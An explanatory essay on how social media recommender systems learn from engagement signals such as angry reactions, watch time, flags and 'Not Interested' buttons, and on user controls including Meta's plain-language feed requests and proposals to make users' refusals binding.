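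In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company could penalise a suspect post by halving its score, but this did not always help, because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

Setting the weight to zero worked better. Users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before. Zero was chosen partly for public relations reasons. In a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, staff say they had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

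Facebook was more reluctant when a fix might reduce activity. Its ranking also boosted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It did so in response to user surveys and to criticism of how election protesters had used the platform before the Capitol riot of January 2021.

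Facebook disputed reporters' conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before social media. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept refining it based on research and user feedback. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said Facebook was working to understand which content creates negative experiences so it could show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

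Lever was describing a second remedy, counting anger against a post. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal launch note on using the predicted chance of an angry reaction to reduce the effect of such reactions on ranking. But people who click the angry icon may not dislike the post. A reader can be furious with a corrupt official and grateful to the journalist who exposed him, and Techdirt reports that Facebook staff discussed anger's role in protests against corrupt and autocratic governments.

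Facebook's engineers eventually corrected the weight given to angry reactions, but no weight could show them what a user was angry about. A positive weight promotes provocative posts, a negative one demotes posts that expose wrongdoing along with the provocative ones, and a weight of zero ignores the reaction. Comments are just as ambiguous. The revision planned for autumn 2020 filtered out deleted comments and comments of a single character, but a civil sentence of criticism passes that kind of filter and counts in the post's favour.

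The episode gives some support to both sides of the dispute over absorption. Facebook changed the weight a year before the leak, so it was not responding to a public scandal, although staff were already thinking about how the number would look. But the change did not reduce activity, and Facebook delayed acting where it expected activity to fall.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Outside researchers can ask more broadly whether a feed ranked for engagement shows people what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered audit of Twitter, meaning that they committed to their plan before collecting data. They compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with those in a chronological timeline and asked users about both.

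The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to an out-group, such as supporters of the other party. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues also found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. This result covers only political tweets, so it does not show that people disliked the ranked feed as a whole.

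In a summary with the same title, Pandey and Milli explain that they wanted to know whether the focus on engagement caused any amplification. Comparing two timelines cannot fully answer that, because a ranked feed differs from a chronological one in more than its weights. For example, it draws on different accounts. The researchers therefore also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry, partisan and hostile material.

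Ranking posts by users' survey answers might, however, reinforce echo chambers. Someone who asks for less abuse from the other party may also ask to see less of that party altogether, and a system that honours the request will remove reasonable opponents as well as rude ones. The audit suggests that treating behaviour as preference was a large part of the problem on Twitter, but that treating survey answers as preference has drawbacks too. The objections did not reach the ranking, because users gave their opinions to the researchers while Twitter recorded their clicks.

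The pattern seems to have continued after Twitter was sold and renamed X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports on a later paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's ranking favours content that provokes anger and shows more of it to people who identify as Democrats.

### Feeds arranged by hand

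*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reports an experiment on what kind of feed Americans aged 18 to 24 would build, which answers about single tweets do not show. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. On average, they gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with those posts.

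The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given it at most one coin, and they analysed 20 of the interviews. We therefore cannot infer from their results how common the gap is. Each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged 15 real posts into a good feed for that person, with the option to discard some. The researchers compared each arrangement with the same posts sorted by their original engagement on Facebook.

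The feeds that participants made by hand overlapped less with the engagement order than random feeds did (p = 0.01), on a measure that gives most weight to the top positions. Participants tended to demote or discard the posts that the engagement order put first, rather than just ignoring popularity. Several described that order as a machine for controversy, and one called it a "war zone".

This baseline was much cruder than a real recommender, though, because it used totals from the whole Facebook audience and no information about the person. The researchers had also included contrasting pairs in the inventory, such as a fact-checker and a conspiracy page, so a person's taste could easily differ from what was popular. The gap might have disappeared if all 15 posts had been about gardening.

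The hand-made feeds are relevant to the worry about echo chambers because they mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement-based ordering did. Balance was also one of the values participants mentioned most. But participants were choosing for somebody else, from a selection that already contained both sides. It is easier to choose opposing views for another person than to ask for them yourself, which may explain why this result looks better than the one from Twitter.

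Stated preferences can also fail when users lack the knowledge to apply them. Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know the American news outlets well enough to recognise one, and they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement ranking would. Another recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought many more. A lower weight on likes would have reduced their number, but the system still could not have detected that the like was a lapse.

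### Watching a video and then reporting it

The difficulty is greater on short-video apps, where watch time is a central signal. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese app Kuaishou. The dataset covers a month of viewing in spring 2022 and, unusually, records when people pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report". The researchers kept the users who had pressed either button at least once, about 29% of the total. Further filtering left 7,601 people and 56 million viewings.

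They then compared watch times for the videos that users had flagged with watch times for the rest. The two distributions looked the same, with a peak near zero, where people had skipped at once, and a smaller one near the full length. Many people had watched a video to the end and flagged it anyway. If watch time measured what people want, users should have watched the flagged videos for much less time.

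De Toni and colleagues think people may examine an objectionable video more closely before reporting it. When users skipped a video the first time they saw it and flagged it the second, they watched for an average of half a second the first time and nearly 11 seconds the second. The flagging options also take several taps to reach, and if the video keeps playing in the meantime, the time spent making the complaint adds to the evidence of interest.

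Flags are very rare, even among people who use them, which limits how much giving them a large negative weight would help. About 60% of these users flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in a hundred. A model therefore has few examples to learn from, and most unwelcome videos receive no complaint. Some flags had little effect even on the flagged video, since about 8% of the users saw a video again after flagging it.

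De Toni and colleagues propose taking the flags out of the score altogether and using them to set a limit. Someone chooses α, the largest acceptable share of unwanted videos. The software recommends only videos that score above a threshold λ, and it sets λ at the lowest value that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here *R*(λ) is the average share of flagged videos among *n* past cases that the engineers set aside for testing. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold has to keep the flagged share in those cases to about 0.9% or less, which leaves a small margin for chance variation. The expected share of flagged videos then stays within the limit if future cases resemble the past ones and a higher threshold never lets in a larger share of flagged videos. The software replaces the videos it removes with ones that the user has already watched without complaint.

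In a weighted sum, enough predicted watch time can outweigh any number of flags. A limit on flags prevents this, so it changes the objective in a way that a new weight does not. But the limit still depends on people flagging videos, so a video that users dislike but only swipe past counts as safe.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In the cases so far, the recommender drew the wrong conclusions from what users did unprompted. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked its users to stop watching, and its recommender learned from their responses. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied the campaign as a randomised experiment.

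From 29 April to 6 May, the software added a bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Everyone else kept the normal ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 active users from each group.

About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Because most of the campaign group never received a reminder, Luo and colleagues divide the difference in use by the difference in exposure. They estimate that people who received a reminder because of the bonus spent 93% more time on the app in those hours. They call the effects unusually large for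 such a small change to the feed, at most one video in about 400 a day.

Eight weeks after the campaign and its bonus had ended, the campaign group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's. Its overall use stayed between 0.8% and 1% higher for six weeks, then became indistinguishable from the control group's.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. Some users would have enjoyed celebrity videos and similar entertainment, but the recommender had rarely shown them any, so it had no data showing this interest. When the campaign showed them a celebrity, they watched, and the recommender updated its estimate of their tastes.

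Several results fit this account. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change, and neither did viewing of live streams, which are not part of the short-video ranking. The mix of recommended videos also changed and did not revert. Over the following eight weeks, games' share of the feed was 3.9% larger than in the control group, while books' share was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had appeared more often in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment generally gained more.

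The clips may instead have acted as advertisements and given people a new appetite for celebrity entertainment. To test this, the researchers measured how much of each category people watched when the feed offered it. That proportion rose in almost every category, whether or not celebrity fans favoured it, which suggests better-chosen videos more than a new interest in celebrities. They say they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made users fonder of the app in general.

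The random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the campaign raised use, but there are other reasons to be cautious about attributing most of the rise to the recommender's learning. The campaign group spent more of its time on the app at night, and the ranking takes the time of day into account, so part of the shift towards games may reflect when people were watching. The recommended share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as the researchers' theory predicts, but the differences between those groups are not statistically significant.

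If the explanation is right, no change to the bonus would have made the campaign work. A larger bonus would have shown the clips to more people and given the recommender more data to learn from. Its predictions may even have improved, since people watched a greater share of what it offered them. But the feed had no measure of whether people went to bed, and as in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, it could get better at predicting behaviour without serving people any better. The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, so it does not show whether users were worse off. To pursue the campaign's stated aim in its ranking, the platform would have had to lower a video's score for late-night viewing, but it earns advertising revenue and sales commissions from the time people spend watching.

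## Buttons and written requests that tell a feed to stop

The viewers in the sleep campaign had not asked the platform for anything, but people who want to ask have many ways to do it. Meta's *User Control*, a list the company updated in March 2026, describes about twenty controls across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X.

Some of these controls are filters. If a vegetarian adds "meat" to a list of hidden words, the software leaves out suggested posts with that word in the caption or hashtags. A user who snoozes suggested posts gets none for 30 days. Other controls only give the recommender more evidence. Pressing "Not interested" on a recommended post informs the ranking, and clicking the "X" to hide a Facebook post trains the system to show fewer similar posts.

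Users can check a word filter by looking for the blocked word in their feed. They cannot check a button this way if it only supplies evidence about their preferences, because they cannot see the feed they would have had without pressing it. Someone has to run an experiment to find out whether the system acted on the request.

### Testing the buttons

In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, reports an experiment on YouTube's feedback controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. The researchers randomised which feedback signals the volunteers sent, then examined the recommendations that followed. The controls influenced what YouTube recommended, but Mozilla called the effect "meager" and found that most unwanted videos still got through. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants. Many had worked out their own methods of controlling recommendations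 by trial and error, with limited success. People generally felt that the controls changed nothing, perhaps because a small effect is hard to notice when rejected videos keep appearing.

Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in the same year. Tom Alison, head of Facebook's core app, said pressing one would probably affect the feed for 30 to 60 days, the South China Morning Post reported. He called the buttons a more "time-bound" signal than a like. Meta had noticed that some users liked a post and then asked to see less of the same.

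The audit of TikTok by Kaplan and colleagues gives a more detailed picture of what a button does. It tested the mobile app, where most people use TikTok, while earlier audits had mainly used the website. It also dealt with a problem in most feed experiments. A feed depends on everything an account has done, so if two accounts have watched different videos, any later difference between their feeds may come from their histories rather than the button.

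So the researchers cloned accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok's servers while one account scrolled, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. To check the method, they fetched the next 200 videos for one original account, four clones and three fresh accounts, without reporting any viewing to TikTok. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than the fresh accounts.

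The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its For You feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. A language model classified the videos as on or off topic. Of the 200 videos in each feed, 89 were on topic for cooking, 89 for betting and 76 for fitness. For comparison, an account that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos, three fitness videos and three betting videos.

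The second phase added refusals. In a preliminary test, the researchers made six clones of an account that had shown an interest in cooking. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from cooking's share of a feed that had never been personalised.

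This is a strong result for the button, especially because accounts using it in the main experiment watched each video on the topic before rejecting it. TikTok therefore had evidence of both interest and refusal for the same video, and the refusal generally outweighed the interest.

Still, 4.75% of 200 videos is nine or ten videos. The true number was probably a little higher, because the language model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when the researchers checked it against human judges. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might reasonably say the button had failed. Discussing users who complain that it doesn't work, Kaplan and colleagues likewise point out that a button can have a large measurable effect and still fall short of what people expect. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the Share menu or press and hold the video.

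### What counted as a relapse

For the main experiment, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times for each topic. In the third phase, they split each pair of accounts that had been rejecting the topic in the same way. One account kept skipping or pressing the button, while the other began watching every video on the topic again. If the second account then received significantly more of those videos, the researchers counted it as a relapse.

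| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When they returned to the topic, 11 of the 15 accounts that had skipped it relapsed, compared with 5 of the 15 that had used the button. So the button's effect often lasted even after an account's behaviour suggested renewed interest in the topic.

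The accounts in the audit that relapsed had stopped pressing the button and gone back to watching every video on the topic. Descriptions of the audit do not always make this second change clear. Its abstract says that a topic dominated many accounts' feeds again once they stopped indicating disinterest. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, published by the researchers' university, warns that users may need to keep clicking because rejected topics may return "within minutes after stopping", and mentions the return to watching only further down. A reader could easily conclude that the button's effect wears off. No account stopped pressing the button and then merely skipped the topic, so the experiment cannot show how long a refusal lasts when the user does nothing to contradict it.

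The topic may have returned even in runs counted as having no relapse, because each comparison involved only two accounts with 200 videos each, and the researchers required 99% confidence before counting a relapse. If the account that kept objecting saw 10 videos on the topic, its twin would have had to see about 25 to count as a relapse. Five runs per topic are also too few to show much about why betting returned less often than fitness. TikTok restricts gambling content, which may be part of the reason. The scarcity of betting videos alone is a poor explanation, since fitness videos were just as rare in the feed of the account that skipped everything.

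Whether these relapses are a fault depends on what the button means. If a man rejects cooking videos while dieting in January but watches every one he is offered in March, his tastes or circumstances have changed, and a feed that still followed his January refusals would be out of date. The button also applies to a single video, so TikTok cannot tell from a press whether he objects to the recipe, the cook or food in general, or for how long. The accounts that only skipped videos had never made a request, so their 11 relapses are what one would expect from any system that learns from viewing.

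Sports betting is the opposite case. A woman who is trying to stop gambling may press the button to reject betting videos *because* she knows she will watch them if they appear. Her later viewing is the behaviour she wanted help with, not evidence that she has changed her mind. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a recommender that lets the viewing cancel the button press puts her impulsive self's choice ahead of her deliberate self's.

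Both people would leave the same record, a series of refusals followed by a series of completed videos. The scripted accounts had no reasons for their responses, so we cannot tell from the audit which of the two they resembled, and TikTok has the same difficulty with real users. Unless it asks them or finds out some other way, any rule it adopts will be wrong for one of them.

Refusals could also work better or worse for real users than for the scripted accounts. Few people would reject a topic so consistently. But most would find something else to watch, and the feed could show them that instead, whereas the scripted accounts showed no new interest. The researchers left out likes, follows and comments.

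Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a company offering a button has to make it work as promised, and that failing to do so would be deceptive design under European law. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's request for comment by publication. The audit clearly shows that the button reduces a topic while people use it, so the charge would depend on whether TikTok promised more than that, such as remembering the refusal after the user resumes watching.

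### Requests in the user's own words

When a user presses a button, the system has to infer what they objected to. Since December 2025, Meta has been introducing controls that let people say what they object to.

| Control | App | Introduced | How long a request lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm | Instagram | December 2025 for Reels, April 2026 for Explore, June 2026 for the main feed | No limit announced |
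| Dear Algo | Threads | February 2026 | Three days |
| Your Algo | Threads | June 2026 | One, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm, with requests in plain language | Facebook | October 2026 | Added interests get extra weight for a limited period |

Threads users were writing posts addressed to the "dear threads algo" before Meta built Dear Algo, and Mark Zuckerberg said those posts inspired the feature, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user types "Dear Algo" in a public post and adds what they want to see more or less of. The software then adjusts their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts the request gets the same adjustment.

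Boltanski and Chiapello might see this as another company turning its critics' complaints into a product. Each request is also a public post that can attract replies and reposts, so even asking for less of something can add to the activity on Threads. But the feature also lets the feed change in response to requests these users were already making. Meta soon launched Your Algo, which keeps requests private, according to Interaksyon's *Meta’s Threads reaches 500 million monthly users, rolls out new features* (2026). Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* reports that users can choose how long each request lasts, up to a week.

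Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has updated with each expansion, describes a control that starts with an AI-generated summary of the inferred topics that shape a person's recommendations. The user can remove topics or type in new ones, and the change applies to all parts of the app. A recommended post may then carry a label such as "From Running", which links back to the settings.

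Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technology in a June 2026 essay, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking systems still place posts on a map, much as Koren and colleagues did with films, and people cannot read the coordinates. Large language models can now examine a cluster of neighbouring posts and name it, for example "men's fashion", so Instagram can tell users in words which parts of the map it associates with them. To handle a typed request, the system has to translate in the other direction, from the user's words to the posts those words describe.

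The named topics let users discover a mistaken inference before it fills their feed. However, a request can only be as precise as the system's categories. If the software groups all food content in one cluster, it will have difficulty showing recipes without weight-loss advice.

### How a request combines with behaviour

Besides finding the right posts, the system must rank them by combining the request with what it has already learned from the user's behaviour. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Meta says that Facebook's recommendations can change within the same session, but also that it combines users' instructions with existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that Facebook gives a newly named interest extra weight for a limited period.

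Once that period is over, the user's behaviour matters more. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told users that engaging with lots of the posts they had requested through Dear Algo "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. A temporary request can therefore become a lasting preference without the user repeating it.

A simple example suggests that requests for less may work differently. In a hypothetical feed, a typical post scores 0.60, but for one user, baseball posts score 0.40 and alarming news posts score 0.90. She asks for more baseball and less alarming news for three days, and the software doubles the baseball score and halves the news score.

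| Posts | Score before | Score during the request | What she does | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.40 | 0.80 | Watches most of them | 0.70 |
| Alarming news | 0.90 | 0.45 | Hardly sees any | 0.90 |

The baseball posts now rank above a typical post even without the temporary adjustment, because three days of viewing have raised her predicted interest. The news posts fell below the typical score, so she rarely had a chance to ignore one, and the system gathered almost no evidence against them. When the request ends, the news posts return to the top. These numbers are invented. A platform could avoid the problem by treating the request itself as lasting evidence about her tastes. But if the platform only adjusts the scores temporarily, asking for less of something can leave the prediction unchanged, even though asking for more can change it.

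Someone who wants a topic gone for good may then have to renew the request every week. This is inconvenient for people avoiding television spoilers, one of the uses Meta suggests, though they may need only a few days. It is worse for people trying to avoid gambling.

Written requests also do not change the purpose of the ranking. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes models that help to select "content you're most likely to engage with". If a user asks for running videos, the system can still choose the ones she is most likely to watch, comment on or share, and some of those may be about the injuries and crash diets she would rather avoid.

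### What users cannot ask for

When Instagram extended its Your Algorithm feature to the main feed, the feature accepted topics such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor", but not a request about whose posts to show. The reporter for Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* asked for "posts from people I follow" and got the error message "no results found".

In his essay, Mosseri acknowledged why people might want to make that request. He wrote that following an account used to be a meaningful way to shape one's feed, but as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working". He argued that the change was inevitable because friends had moved their personal moments to stories and private messages, and the main feed would otherwise have gone quiet. He said Instagram was working on requests about people, moods and types of content. In the meantime, users who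 wanted to see only the accounts they followed could switch to a separate "following" feed.

Instagram partly grants the request, but the user has to leave the main feed and open a separate one to get what she asked for. She cannot set the main feed to show more of her friends' posts while keeping its recommendations.

Threads has its own restrictions. Hayes gave two main reasons for rejecting a Dear Algo request, both of them sensible. Either the user has asked for more of something that the app forbids or will not recommend, or there are too few posts on the subject.

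TikTok lets users turn topics up or down through a setting called Manage Topics, and also offers keyword filters. Trattner points out that the company openly says the topic controls do not remove subjects entirely. A user who wants none of a topic can use Manage Topics only to ask for less of it.

A list of interests gives users no way to object to how the feed chooses posts. The missing request for followed accounts is a small example, since it concerns how posts are selected rather than what they are about. Mosseri says that giving people more control is in Instagram's interest "as a business". That may well be true of control over topics, since a better description of someone's interests helps the company hold their attention, but it is less obviously true of a request that would make the app easier to stop using.

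There is little independent evidence on how well these buttons and requests work. Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes a November 2026 review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student there. Moy examined YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and identified nine common types of control, which varied widely between platforms. He concluded that there was "little understanding" of how platforms label content or how the tools alter people's feeds. His review compared the platforms' controls but did not measure their effects. Engadget's failed request shows that one instruction was unavailable in June, but not how well the available ones worked.

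Using the cloning method, researchers could give two accounts the same history, have one ask for less of a topic, and compare the feeds while the request was in effect and after it expired. They could then have both accounts watch the topic again. Including an account that only skipped the topic would be just as important, because it would show whether the old prediction returns when the user has done nothing to revive it.

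### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, begins his argument with the example of a friend being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks you read everything you can find about it. The results are reassuring and you stop worrying, but your feed may keep showing you content about the illness because your behaviour looked like an interest in it. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than what we deliberately ask for today.

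Most platforms would now accept a request to see less about the illness. Handling that request becomes harder if you open one article on the subject a week later, because your behaviour then contradicts your instruction. If the recommender weighs both as signals, enough reading will outweigh the instruction, and you will not know when that has happened.

Trattner proposes separating training, in which the system goes on learning from what people do, from correction, in which a person tells it that a particular inference is wrong or no longer welcome. Current feeds tend to merge the two. A correction should have a defined effect that later behaviour does not weaken. The system could still learn new interests, but it would have to stop relearning the one the user had rejected.

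Instagram lets users reset all their recommendations, but it begins to personalise them again from later interactions. A reset suits somebody who wants a fresh start, but not somebody who wants to remove one topic. That person may expect the topic to stay removed, and may not want to lose many useful inferences to get rid of one bad one.

Under his proposal, each correction would need a clear scope. A reader might want to keep following her local newspaper but see fewer unsolicited disaster videos, so the control should distinguish the source from the subject and style of coverage. Pausing recommendations on a subject should not remove accounts she follows or stop her from finding the subject through search. Since topics overlap and software will misclassify some posts, the platform should show how it interpreted her request and let her correct mistakes.

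Each correction would also need a duration. Seeing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and people should be able to tell which one they are making. If a user chooses a month, one related article should not end the pause early. The platform should also tell her what will replace the topic, such as posts from followed accounts, topics she has selected, or whatever is popular.

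Trattner sets out three requirements. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms should let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and should explain how they will choose recommendations afterwards. He would allow a softer "show less" control to keep adapting to behaviour, provided people understand what it does.

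TikTok's "Not Interested" button doesn't specify scope or duration, so it is closer to the soft kind of control. Trattner's rule would let TikTok revise its estimate when an account returns to cooking videos, but would require it to disregard the same viewing if the user had excluded cooking until further notice. With both controls available, the dieter could use the soft one and the gambler the firm one, and TikTok would no longer have to guess which kind of user it was dealing with.

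A sceptic could object that the proposal gives too much weight to the user's past choices. Someone who excluded politics after a bitter election may have forgotten the setting a year later and may miss news she would now want. Making exclusions visible and easy to reverse would address this, but reversing them cannot be too easy. If the gambler can lift his exclusion with one tap while a betting video is on the screen, it protects him little more than the soft button does. A delay before the change takes effect might help, though it would annoy users who had simply changed their minds.

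A more practical difficulty is that classifiers make mistakes. The language model in the TikTok audit missed about a fifth of cooking videos, and TikTok's own classifier may be better or worse. A firm exclusion can only remove the videos that the software recognises. If the platform widens the filter to catch the rest, it will also remove some videos that the user wanted. Changing how long an exclusion lasts will not solve this, so a company should be careful about promising that a topic will disappear.

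Few people may ever use such controls, since Cunningham and colleagues reported low take-up of existing ones. Letting people type requests in plain language may help, since typing a sentence is easier than finding a menu. But Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. He also warns that a successful test of a control would show only that it works as described, not that it reduces polarisation or improves mental health.

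European law already has some rules on how accessible such controls must be, but Trattner's central proposal goes further because it would make some refusals binding on the recommender. This would barely reduce viewing when people exclude topics they have lost interest in, since they would not have watched those videos anyway. Viewing would fall most when someone excludes a subject they still find hard to resist, and a company's willingness to honour those requests would be much better evidence of responsiveness than giving users another way to ask for more of a topic they like.

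## Users who click to train the algorithm or mislead it

Few feeds let users refuse as firmly as Trattner proposes, so many people try to steer their feed through the behaviour it already learns from. Someone may skip a song she enjoys because she does not want a week of similar songs. Someone else may click "like" on a dull post because he wants to keep seeing its author.

Most recommenders treat a skip only as evidence of what the viewer thinks of that video. But a viewer who knows that skipping affects her future feed may also skip to change it, and the log records both kinds of skip in the same way. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this behaviour "strategization" in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. It is deliberate, unlike the impulsive scrolling in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where people do things they would rather not do, but it still gives the system inaccurate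 data about the user's immediate taste.

### A test with a music player

Cen and colleagues wanted to change what people believed about a recommender without changing its recommendations. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' actions could not affect which songs came next.

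The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a random third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest received no new information.

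People told that likes mattered rated 2.9 more songs than those told nothing new, and people told that listening time mattered rated 3.0 fewer. The first group averaged 11.7 ratings and the second 6.4, a difference of about 80% from a small change in the instructions. Promising participants recommendations added 3.6 ratings, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls. Participants who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, which gave them more songs to react to.

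The evidence on listening time is weaker. A strategic listener who believes that the algorithm tracks listening time should spend longer on favourites and skip other songs sooner, which would make her listening times more varied. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the message about listening time did not mention likes, yet likes fell. They add that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose and could not easily guess what the other half of the participants had read. Hints about how an algorithm learns should matter most to people who expect something back from it, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. Their explanation is that people already assumed, from services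 like Spotify, that likes count most. Some participants may instead have just followed the hint.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, and ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions whose results varied widely. The answers are more useful as a record of motives. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others kept several YouTube accounts, or used private browsing so that a single search would not change their recommendations.

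The experiment could not show whether these strategies work, because the songs were chosen at random. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues found that, at least on TikTok, skipping videos about a topic reduces how often the topic appears.

### Swipes and searches meant as messages

Engineers usually divide feedback into explicit and implicit. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, argue that this division leaves out behaviour that systems treat as implicit but users intend as an instruction. Between December 2022 and April 2023, they interviewed 34 people in China, most of whom used Douyin, the short-video app, or Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing posts and videos. They identified six kinds of explicit feedback, nine of intentional implicit feedback and thirteen of unintentional implicit feedback.

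The explicit kinds include blocking, reporting and pressing "Not interested", which 21 people mentioned. Among the intentional implicit kinds, 20 people mentioned ignoring or swiping past a post, 19 starting a new search, 14 opening a post or its comments, and 12 leaving the app for a while or switching to another. Fewer mentioned lingering on a post, liking, following or refreshing the feed. One person talked loudly about a subject, hoping the app would overhear. The unintentional kinds include sharing a post with a friend or buying something without meaning to change the feed.

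People chose different kinds of feedback for different purposes. When they wanted more variety, 24 of the 29 instances the researchers counted were intentional implicit feedback, most often a search for something new. When they wanted to get rid of inappropriate content, 10 of 12 instances were explicit feedback. One woman swiped past instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. Douyin's software has no way to distinguish her swipe from one made out of boredom.

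The same ambiguity caused problems for users who wanted to be understood. One participant searched for exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had searched repeatedly for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, and her feed kept filling with its merchandise even after she moved on to a different series and searched for that.

Most of the participants were between 18 and 25, and the study counted how many people mentioned a behaviour, not how often they did it. It is therefore better evidence that these tactics exist than of how common they are. It does show a practical problem for any company that infers preferences from behaviour, because a search can be a request for information, an attempt to influence the algorithm, or both.

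### A viewer who pretends to like only horror

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, use game theory to analyse how such hints affect a platform. In their main example, a film service sorts users into three types: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like everything. The service earns one point for each click. A user gains a point for clicking on a film she likes and loses one for clicking on a film she dislikes.

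Suppose the catalogue is half horror and half comedy, and one viewer likes three-quarters of the horror films and half of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the software classes her as someone who likes everything and shows her both genres equally. She likes 62.5 of every 100 films it recommends. If she ignores every comedy, even those she likes, the software classes her as a horror fan and shows her only horror. This deception helps both her and the platform, because she now likes 75 of every 100 films and the platform gets 75 clicks instead of 62.5.

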